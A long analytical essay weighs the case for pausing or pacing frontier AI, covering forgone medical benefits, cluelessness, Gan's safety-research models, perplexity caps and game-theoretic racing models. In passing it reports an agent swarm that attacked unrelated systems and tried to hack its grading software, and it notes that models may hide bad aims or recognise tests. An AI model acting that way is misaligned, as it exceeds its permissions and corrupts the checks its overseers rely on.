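| Half a human one | 0.14 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 90% of a human one | 0.7 | 6 | 63 |

On these figures, Barnett's argument is stronger than Denkenberger's reply suggests. If an AI civilisation would be half as valuable as a human one and people have a 10% chance of keeping control, the required cut is 0.8 points, about the same as the 0.76 points needed for people alive today if AI would end all deaths. But if an AI civilisation would be worth nothing, the required cut stays at 0.07 points, however likely people are to lose control later. The result depends mostly on the average value of w, the worth of an AI civilisation relative to a human one, so anyone who gives even odds to a lifeless AI civilisation and to one as good as ours should use 50%.

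The bottom row of the table implies that an impartial person who was sure that AI successors would be nearly as valuable as people should want to build them quickly, before some other catastrophe intervenes, even at a considerable risk that they kill everyone. Few accelerationists would welcome that conclusion, and Barnett does not argue for it. He accepts that a takeover would be an absolute disaster for people now alive, and he would gladly delay AI by a year to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points. He would not delay it by ten years to cut the risk by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At today's death rate the figure would be about 620 million, but his conclusion still holds. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by more than seven points to be worthwhile.

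Many people would also object to an AI takeover even if the AIs led happy lives, because they want humans to keep shaping the future. Barnett considers this a form of speciesism, a preference for one species for its own sake. He points out that every generation dies and leaves the world to others, and asks why AI successors should be so much worse than human ones. His critics answer that people share far more with their grandchildren than they are likely to share with an AI. People also raise the next generation and choose to hand the world to it, while a takeover would give them no choice.

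Barnett tries to show with a thought experiment that most people care little about the survival of the human species. In one future, everyone now alive gets 100 wonderful years and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone gets two miserable years and a painful death, and then new human beings take over. Nearly everyone would prefer the first. But that future also gives them 98 more years and a much better life, so their choice shows only that they care about other things more than the survival of the species. A fairer test would give people the same lives in both futures and vary only who came afterwards.

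Barnett also rejects any morality in which 10²³ possible people make everyone now alive count for almost nothing. That is a reasonable objection to just adding up lives, but it doesn't require ignoring future people altogether. Greenblatt's figures, for instance, made existential catastrophe about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, which gives the future great weight without making the present negligible.

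### Is the far future too uncertain to count?

Another reason Barnett concentrates on people alive today is that nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. Experts can't even agree about the effects of housing rules over the next twenty or thirty years. A government would be wrong to start a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would do good in a billion years. He therefore thinks policies should be judged by their near-term effects.

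For many choices, an expected-value calculation can leave out the unknown effects. Helping someone across a road may change which children are born and, eventually, the course of history. But the helper has no more reason to expect a change for the worse than for the better. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues that such effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between the options, however large they turn out to be.

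She thinks the problem is harder when there are specific reasons to expect long-run effects in both directions. Delaying AI, for example, might give safety researchers time to prevent a takeover, but it might also let a more reckless developer get ahead or leave the world exposed to war. These considerations don't cancel merely because they conflict, and it would be surprising if they balanced exactly, so some of the uncertainty remains.

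Extinction is easier to reason about than housing policy because it is permanent. Ord explains that an existential catastrophe could happen within our lifetimes, that it would rule out recovery, and that people can act to prevent it. Valuing its prevention only requires judging that the future would be better with people than without them, not forecasting the next billion years in detail. *Consequentialism and cluelessness* also lists work against existential risk as a possible exception to our usual ignorance about long-run effects.

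Other effects of AI policy may disappear with time. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of the light bulb, which someone else would probably have invented soon if Edison had not. But moral progress could have lasting effects if it came before people made irreversible decisions about global institutions or the treatment of digital minds. The effects of a pause could also last for as long as civilisation does, if researchers used it to learn how to prevent a takeover that would otherwise have happened. If the pause only delayed that takeover by two years, it would make almost no difference to the far future.

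*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) also offers a more formal defence of near-term priorities. It proposes that when people have no idea which option is better for some of those affected, they should set those effects aside and decide by the rest. In its example, a donor can either pay for malaria nets, which save a child's life, or grant a sick child's wish. Saving the life is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. The outcome for future generations is worth 50 if natural resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets, because saving lives may lead to a larger population.

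Granting the wish is then worth 6 in total (1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100), while the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15, so an ordinary calculation can't rank them. Bracketing sets aside the effect on future generations and favours the nets by 10 to 1. Kollin and colleagues believe the method generally favours near-term causes over long-term ones. However, it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. They offer a version for repeated choices that stops such rankings from leading people to give up value for nothing.

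The dispute is still open. Anthony DiGiovanni, who worked on the bracketing paper, argues elsewhere that the evidence about the far future is too poor to support even a best guess about which actions make the world better overall. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer to his argument. One reader replied that rough probabilities work well for short-term decisions and that long-term decisions are no different in principle. DiGiovanni answered that choosing one number is arbitrary when the evidence fits many others equally well. If he is right, people lose their impartial long-run reasons both for speeding AI up and for slowing it down.

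Even if we set aside the far future, AI risk still belongs in the calculation. An AI takeover in 2035 would kill the same people whom Barnett hopes AI medicine will save, and those deaths would be a near-term effect. Charlie Guthmann, who also commented on Barnett's post, objected that nobody can claim ignorance about AI's harms and then treat its benefits as guaranteed.

Rapid change may also make the benefits harder to foresee. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, suggested that predictions fail after a certain amount of change, however many years that takes. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, he would expect reliable forecasts to reach only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. A cure for ageing that arrived 15 years after AGI would then be too far off to predict too, although much of the case for speed depends on it. That leaves the risk to people now alive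 to be weighed against the benefits they might see fairly soon, and the answer depends on how much of that risk a delay would remove.

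## How much safety would a delay buy?

A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time well, which they can do in roughly four ways. Alignment researchers look for ways to train systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, hoping to spot dangerous plans that its answers don't reveal. Testers check for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. Governments can set up institutions, such as inspectorates with the power to block a release, so that companies have to act on what the researchers and testers find.

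Institutions may be the slowest of the four. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. AI models, he writes, took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The safety-progress rate, s, combines the effects of all this work, and guesses about it vary widely. If the risk starts at Ord's 10%, McAleese's guess that a year of alignment research removes one percentage point gives an s of 10%. Greenblatt's guess that a two-year pause would remove a third or a half of the risk implies 18% or 29%. Barnett expects a year's pause to achieve very little. The most hopeful figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project. It suggests that good regulation could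 cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If that took a year's delay, s would be 47%, but the forecasters call themselves highly uncertain and offer the 75% and 40% only as an example.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei accepts most of the argument from forgone benefits, and has personal reasons to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so slowing down to study their alignment seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

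Two developments in 2026 convinced Amodei that this had changed. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, there was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the software grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the entire internet.

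He proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments because competition law makes some of this difficult. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He believes this could greatly reduce the risk, but doesn't estimate by how much.

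Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He also objects to comparing AI to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they build it. On that view, the debate should be about how far and how fast the risk can fall, rather than what level of risk would break even.

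The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much more caution, says Amodei asserts without argument that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). A delay of a year or two, spent on slower and more careful work, might remove most of the danger if it comes mostly from haste and carelessness, but might not be nearly enough if nobody yet knows how to control a system much smarter than its makers.

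Karpf questions Anthropic's motives, pointing out that the company was leading the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company does have a commercial reason to favor a slowdown that applies to everyone. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't affect whether safety researchers would make use of the extra time.

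Amodei's question from 2023 is still the best starting point for a case against pacing. If safety researchers can't do much with an extra year, the world loses a year of benefits and gets little in return. It may end up in more danger, because the models already in use remain dangerous for a year longer, and developers may race ahead when the year is over. Each part of this case depends on how productive safety research is.

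### Learning first, then replaying

The economist Li Gan has worked out what a delay could achieve in one detailed scenario, using most of the main numbers from the AI Futures Project. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe (permanent loss of control of AI). A typical company spends 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

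Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model:

hazard rate = hazard rate without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. When safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power, a month of it reduces the danger in all later months by 8.3%, and a year reduces it by 64%. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when AI is improving fastest. By the end, a month at full speed would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

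Gan asks whether a regulator could make two promises at once. One is a ceiling on the danger, which must never exceed about 5% a month for three leading companies combined. The other is a deadline, under which no advance in AI arrives more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. (The deadline stands for the lead over a foreign rival.)

Without any safety knowledge, the danger from merely running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If they use all of the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 for normal development and 12 for delay. So no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline unless safety research is at least 57% (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as Gan assumes.

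Keeping both promises in practice takes somewhat more than that, because the company also has to develop AI. In Gan's solution, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months and does not improve its models. Meanwhile, its computing power quadruples. It then follows the original 18-month path exactly one year late. With four times the computing power, the AI development that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth, which leaves seven eighths for safety research until the end.

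This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because the company has far more computing power and much better models to offer afterwards. If safety research is fully as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the policy with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of learning, and they lose 4.1%.

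Thirty months without service is a much larger sacrifice than most supporters of pacing have in mind. Customers, including hospitals and scientists, would lose the AI they already use as well as the better AI they were hoping for. It is also unclear who would pay for the new chips. The plan works because computing power quadruples in a year, and Gan assumes this happens whatever the company does, even if it has nothing to sell.

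An 8% risk is not low either. The AI Futures Project's example of a ceiling is a 1% risk per company per month, which its forecasters call enormously high. They compare it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If s were 47%, the formula for people alive today, with the actual death rate, would imply waiting until the risk had fallen to about 1%. In Gan's scenario, the wait ends at 8% because of the deadline.

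### A guess in, a guess out

The model takes the safety gained from a delay as an input, so it is not evidence that a delay would reduce the risk this much. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan gets the 8.3% by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's example, treating the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a one-year pause. If the forecasters had guessed that regulation would cut the risk only to 70%, the same calculation would have given a much lower productivity, and the plan would have looked hopeless.

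Gan acknowledges that the inputs are judgments, not estimates. The 75% starting risk is also far above the median of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. A lower starting risk does not change how productive safety research has to be, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion.

A guarantee is a demanding standard, though. People alive today benefit from a year's pause if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.76% in relative terms, because 0.76% of them die during that year. This assumes that successful AI would end all deaths, which is the hardest case for a pause. The results below apply this test using Gan's equations, for a pause at the start with the usual 5% of computing power going to safety.

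| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Productivity needed for a year's pause to pay off, as a share of Gan's figure |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 140% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% could think Gan's figure is ten times too high and still favour the pause. At 1%, there is so little risk to remove that they should oppose the pause even if Gan's figure is right. The case for a delay is therefore stronger than the case for Gan's guarantee, but it still depends on safety research achieving something, because otherwise the pause only adds a year of exposure to existing models.

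### Is late time worth more?

Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that a month of research is worth more once researchers have something close to the dangerous system. Bostrom's safety windfall rests on the same idea. The AI Futures Project agrees, because going too fast is more dangerous late in the process and researchers will by then have smarter AI to help them. Its forecasters therefore criticise rules that limit capability research to a fixed share of computing power, since most of the time these rules gain comes while AI is still fairly weak.

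Gan finds the opposite in the basic scenario, where a pause is worth the most at the very beginning because it protects against everything that follows. A one-year pause at the start, with the capability researchers' computing power moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and after about month 16 most pauses do more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and little future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent.

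Pausing later can still be better than pausing at the start if safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves and half of what researchers learn from the first model no longer applies to the last. Under these assumptions, the best time to start the pause is month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Neither assumption alone makes a noticeable difference.

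Three points is a small gain given how hard it would be to stop halfway through, when the company is moving fast and has the most to lose. Gan and Amodei also disagree less than they seem to, because Gan's "start" is the day AI takes over software engineering completely, which is far beyond anything that existed in 2023. Someone could agree with Amodei that a pause in 2023 would have been premature and with Gan that the next one should not wait until the last moment.

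Another answer to "too early" is to base the timing of a pause on test results. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that companies test their models for dangerous abilities and pause each time a model fails. This avoids arguing about dates but, like Bostrom's testing model, it doesn't work if the AI can recognise a test.

### What should a speed limit measure?

A company that wants to slow down has to decide what to slow. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's record of this measure. Lower perplexity is better, and steady falls have accompanied most of the progress in AI. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a level and not go below it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring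 AI.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. So the heads of two leading AI companies now accept that safety work needs time to catch up.

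Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan released Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found perplexity an inadequate basis for a limit because it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates how much this stage can add by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. A limit on the first stage would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

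Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of this loophole from models that anyone can download. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a one-year cap on perplexity would delay progress by about six months, and possibly by as little as three. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, particularly if companies put all their effort into improvements the cap didn't restrict.

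Companies can also comply with a limit without becoming any safer. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it treats every word containing a Z as impossible, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones.

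Rules about safety research have a similar weakness. If the law required companies to use a quarter of their computing power for safety research, they could relabel some of their capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project suggests making them publish the code and results of their safety research, so that competitors would share any gains in capability. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid giving them away, which would make the research less relevant to their most advanced models. A direct limit on risk avoids the relabelling problem but relies on outside assessors, whom companies would pressure to report that their AI was safe.

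Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap on perplexity, because companies could improve a flawed standard over time and add other limits to it. That seems right as long as nobody treats the first version as sufficient. An imperfect cap delays AI by less than its nominal length, but each month it gains is as useful to safety researchers as any other.

### Chips and algorithms that pile up

Bostrom warned that AI could advance suddenly when a pause ends, because companies would have stockpiled chips and developed better algorithms in the meantime. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang.

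In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples during a year's pause, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A company that then went back to spending half of its computing power on capability research would work twice as fast as before. The remaining development would take about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause would delay the final system by only about 5 months.

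The jump reduces the benefit of a pause but doesn't cancel it. In one of Gan's simulations, a company pauses for a year, moves the freed computing power to safety research, and then resumes with its full research share. The risk is 20%, compared with 15% if it replays development at the old pace. The pause in the 20% case also starts six weeks later, so the jump may not explain the whole difference. Both risks are far below 75%, because the knowledge gained in the pause still protects against later models, however fast they arrive.

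Larsen and colleagues similarly reply that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the later rush does more harm than the earlier months did good. Regulators can also lift the limits gradually, or restrict research on algorithms as well as training. Learning and then replaying also deals with an overhang, since the company spends its extra computing power on safety. But somebody has to hold the company to the old schedule after the pause officially ends, when its new chips would let it go twice as fast. A pause with no rules for restarting is therefore much worse than its supporters may realise.

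### Is safety work keeping up?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safety is not keeping pace with capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of software tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Over roughly the same period, agents at OpenAI attacked systems they had no instructions to attack, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

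Safety research is getting faster too. Anthropic had a team of AI agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in alignment. It measured results against the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

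If all safety research could speed up like that, s might be far higher than anyone has guessed, and a short pause could be worth a great deal. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Problems with a clear score are the easiest to hand over to AI. Much of alignment has no such score, since a model that hides bad aims well can look the same in a test as a model that has none.

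The AI tools that speed up safety research also speed up capability research. In a standard exercise at Anthropic, AI models try to make the code that trains a small AI run faster. The best result was a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, safety research gains no ground on capability research. A slowdown would change this only if it held back capability research and left safety researchers free to use the best AI available.

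Some of the basic science is also very new. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by researchers from several organisations, presents a mathematical framework for working out which pressures in reinforcement learning make misaligned traits more common. The researchers tested it on real training runs, and note that qualitative arguments have dominated the subject until now. Developers could eventually use work like this to estimate how much a given change in training reduces a given kind of misbehaviour, which is close to the number required for Gan's model. For now, companies can track their models' abilities month by month, but have no comparable record of how much safer a month of research has made those models.

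## Would slowing down hand the lead to less careful developers?

A year of safety research achieves little if someone else builds superintelligence in the meantime, so some people who take the danger seriously want to move fast. They argue that if AI is coming anyway, a careful developer that holds back removes little risk and gives the lead to someone more dangerous.

### When racing would be safer

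Let c be the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer builds superintelligence without hurrying, and d the risk if a less careful rival builds it. If the careful developer holds back, the rival has a chance q of getting there first, and the overall risk is q × d + (1 − q) × c. If the careful developer races, assume that it is certain to win but that hurrying adds a to the risk, for a total of c + a. Racing is then safer if

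a < q × (d − c)

Suppose the careful developer's risk is 10%, the rival's is 40%, and the rival has a 60% chance of getting there first if the careful developer holds back. The overall risk with restraint is then 28%. If racing guarantees that the careful developer gets there first but adds 5 percentage points to its risk, the overall risk falls to 15%, so the careful developer should race. Racing reduces the overall risk as long as it adds less than 18 points. Now suppose the rival's risk is only 15% and its chance of getting there first is 40%. The overall risk with restraint is then 12%, and racing reduces it only if it adds less than 2 points. If racing adds 5, the overall risk rises to 15%.

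Racing rarely guarantees victory, though. In the first example, suppose it only cuts the rival's chance of winning from 60% to 50%, and hurrying adds 5 points of risk whoever wins. Racing then removes 3 points of risk instead of 18, which is less than the 5 it adds, so restraint is safer. The q in the inequality should be the amount by which racing lowers the rival's chance of winning.

The argument also conflicts with the one about lives lost to delay, because an advocate of speed can't assume a close rival when estimating the dangers of a pause and no rival when counting the deaths. If a rival would build superintelligence a few months later, patients wait only those few months for its medicine, provided the rival shares it. If nobody else would build it for years, more people die waiting, but safety researchers also have those years to work.

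Anthropic has long based its strategy on this argument. It describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that if democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. Amodei also lists the danger that a dictator could use AI to dominate the world, so his version of d covers lasting tyranny as well as extinction.

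Even then, Amodei did not think racing was desirable in itself. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at that month's World Economic Forum in which Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I would prefer that," Amodei agreed, but he added that a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce. By September he was asking the industry to slow down anyway.

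### Is the careful developer really safer?

Developers are poor judges of the difference between c and d. Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their companies' speed by claiming to be safer than the alternatives (Tan, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2026), but at most one of them can be running the safest company.

Suppose each of three developers would create a 20% risk by winning, but believes its rivals would create a 40% risk. If each also thinks racing would cut its rivals' chance of winning by 60 percentage points, each will accept up to 12 points of extra risk to win. If racing adds 10 points, all three race and the risk rises to 30%, even though without a race it would have been 20% whoever won.

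Some of Anthropic's own staff doubt that c is low. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company in September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger defended Anthropic's efforts but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If no developer has such a plan, the most careful one may be only slightly safer than the rest when building superintelligence.

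Supporters of the bet can reply that developers differ in how careful they are, and that leaving AI to those who worry least would hardly make it safer. That is fair, but a developer's belief that it is more careful than others is weak evidence that it is. Outside evaluators with access to several companies could give better evidence, at least about current practices.

### Can a shared danger stop a race?

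Tan argues that greater danger would not make rivals hold back, even though a catastrophe would kill them too. In his model, two rivals are ready to deploy AGI, the first to deploy takes the whole prize, and a failure harms both equally. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 200 in a catastrophe.

Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.5 × 200 = −100. Each side therefore prefers to deploy first, even though it expects a loss. If each side's loss from a catastrophe were 400 instead of 200, the figures would be −160 and −200, and deploying first would still be better by 40. The loss from catastrophe cancels out because both figures include it equally. Tan calls the conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

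Fear of a rival's AI can even speed up the race. If one side thinks its rival's AI has only a 40% chance of being safe, letting the rival go first is worth −120, and the advantage of deploying rises from 40 to 60. If a catastrophe is also worth −400, the advantage is 80. This is the careful-developer argument again, and it gives the people who are most afraid the strongest reason to deploy.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy immediately if this side doesn't. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −60. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of winning.

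Tan also describes two ways to escape the race after it has started. If the rivals agreed to split the prize equally, deploying first would be worth −85 and waiting −75, so neither would want to go first. A regulator could also penalize whoever deploys an unsafe system. In the example, a penalty above 80 would make waiting better, but the penalty would have to be 400, twice the cost to each side, for the deployer to take full account of the harm to both. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin, so the penalty works best for smaller disasters.

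Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result by letting rivals react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep improving their AI until they choose to stop for good. Each improvement raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the danger of another improvement outweighs the profit. A firm can stop first because it knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. The greater the danger, the sooner they stop, which is the opposite of Tan's result.

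This depends on transparency and trust. Both firms may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels slowly enough, or if each suspects that the other will never stop. In the paper's numerical example, racing for one more period carries a 63% chance of disaster. If news takes two periods to arrive on average, the firms always race until disaster when each thinks its rival has less than about a 9% chance of being willing to stop. If each puts that chance at 50%, two willing firms have at most about a 4% chance of racing forever. A little trust makes such a large difference only because the danger in this example is so extreme.

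Faster detection can also backfire at some low levels of trust, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop at the same time. The result would also change if existing AI remained dangerous after both firms stopped. A high but constant danger would then not restrain them, since stopping would not remove it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can pause and restart. Danger begins when the best AI gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises steadily. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms advance at full speed, and the threshold rises half as fast as AI could advance. If the hazard from racing is at least 10% a year, the paper's formula implies that both firms earn more by keeping pace with the threshold than by racing. Firms race when the danger is low and keep pace with the threshold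 when it is high, and in between either can happen. Keeping pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable systems.

These firms care only about their own lost profits, so they may keep racing at a level of danger that the public would not accept. But the two papers undermine the claim that rivals can't restrain themselves without a government. Whether rivals hold back depends largely on whether each can see what the other is doing in time to respond.

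### Does another careful company help?

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed and makes AGI more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

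Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer if there are few firms and more dangerous if there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore help if there are many firms but do harm if there are few.

The model also suggests when Anthropic's bet would succeed. A safety-focused company that joins the race and competes like everyone else adds to the pressure on the others. If it can convince rivals that it will go slowly, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. A careful entrant therefore helps most by credibly committing to caution, which is hard to do while also promising never to fall behind.

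### How long can the leader wait?

A developer with a lead can use some of it for safety and still finish first. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The AI Futures Project assumes a lead of four to eight months, but thinks the follower would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains how the second number can be larger than the first. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. Once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to copy. If u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own, then at constant research speeds

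catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If copying provides four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and a six-month lag becomes 12 months. If it provides only a third, u is 0.5 and the same lag becomes about seven months. Nobody has measured the share, but Gan infers 81% from the AI Futures Project's guesses.

The effect of a pause also depends on who stops. A company that pauses alone can lose its lead to a domestic competitor. A national halt stops domestic competitors too, so the country can pause until foreign developers catch up. If the halt continues after that, another country takes the lead, which is what Amodei feared. Under an international agreement, both sides stop and the gap stays the same.

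The table gives the worldwide risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario, where the follower is six months behind the leader and half as productive at safety research.

| What the two countries do | Risk if the first to finish can end the danger from the other | Risk if the other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| The leader alone limits its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
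| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A limit on monthly risk lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader in the last and most dangerous stretch, so the follower gets closer and the world faces two very dangerous programmes for longer. A pause at the start works much better, but it uses up the entire lead.

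Every policy does badly in the right-hand column, because a careful winner helps little if it can't stop the loser from causing a catastrophe. Racing has this problem too, since winning makes the world safe in these calculations only if the winner can then shut down everyone else's AI or protect against it.

The leader can gain time by protecting its research. If better security halved the rate at which ideas leak to the follower, the leader could pause for 15 months instead of 12, and the risk in the left-hand column would fall from 29% to 18%. These figures rest on the same guesses as Gan's other work, including a 75% risk at full speed, so comparisons between them are more useful than the percentages themselves.

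### How long would an agreement last?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner dismissed hopes for a safety treaty as "fanciful", in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also considers traditional arms control ill suited to AGI. But Gan notes that rivals have reached hard agreements before, such as the limits on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, when they could check each other's compliance. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited facilities.

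Gan asks whether both countries would choose to comply. In his example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of inspections, a race is worth 1.0, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race. Cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it, but at 32% a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

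The pause becomes harder to enforce over time because both countries keep installing chips, so a secret programme could move faster if it started later. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors therefore have to detect a secret programme sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, shortly before month 19.

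| Change to the example | When both countries would comply |
|---|---|
| No change | Until month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
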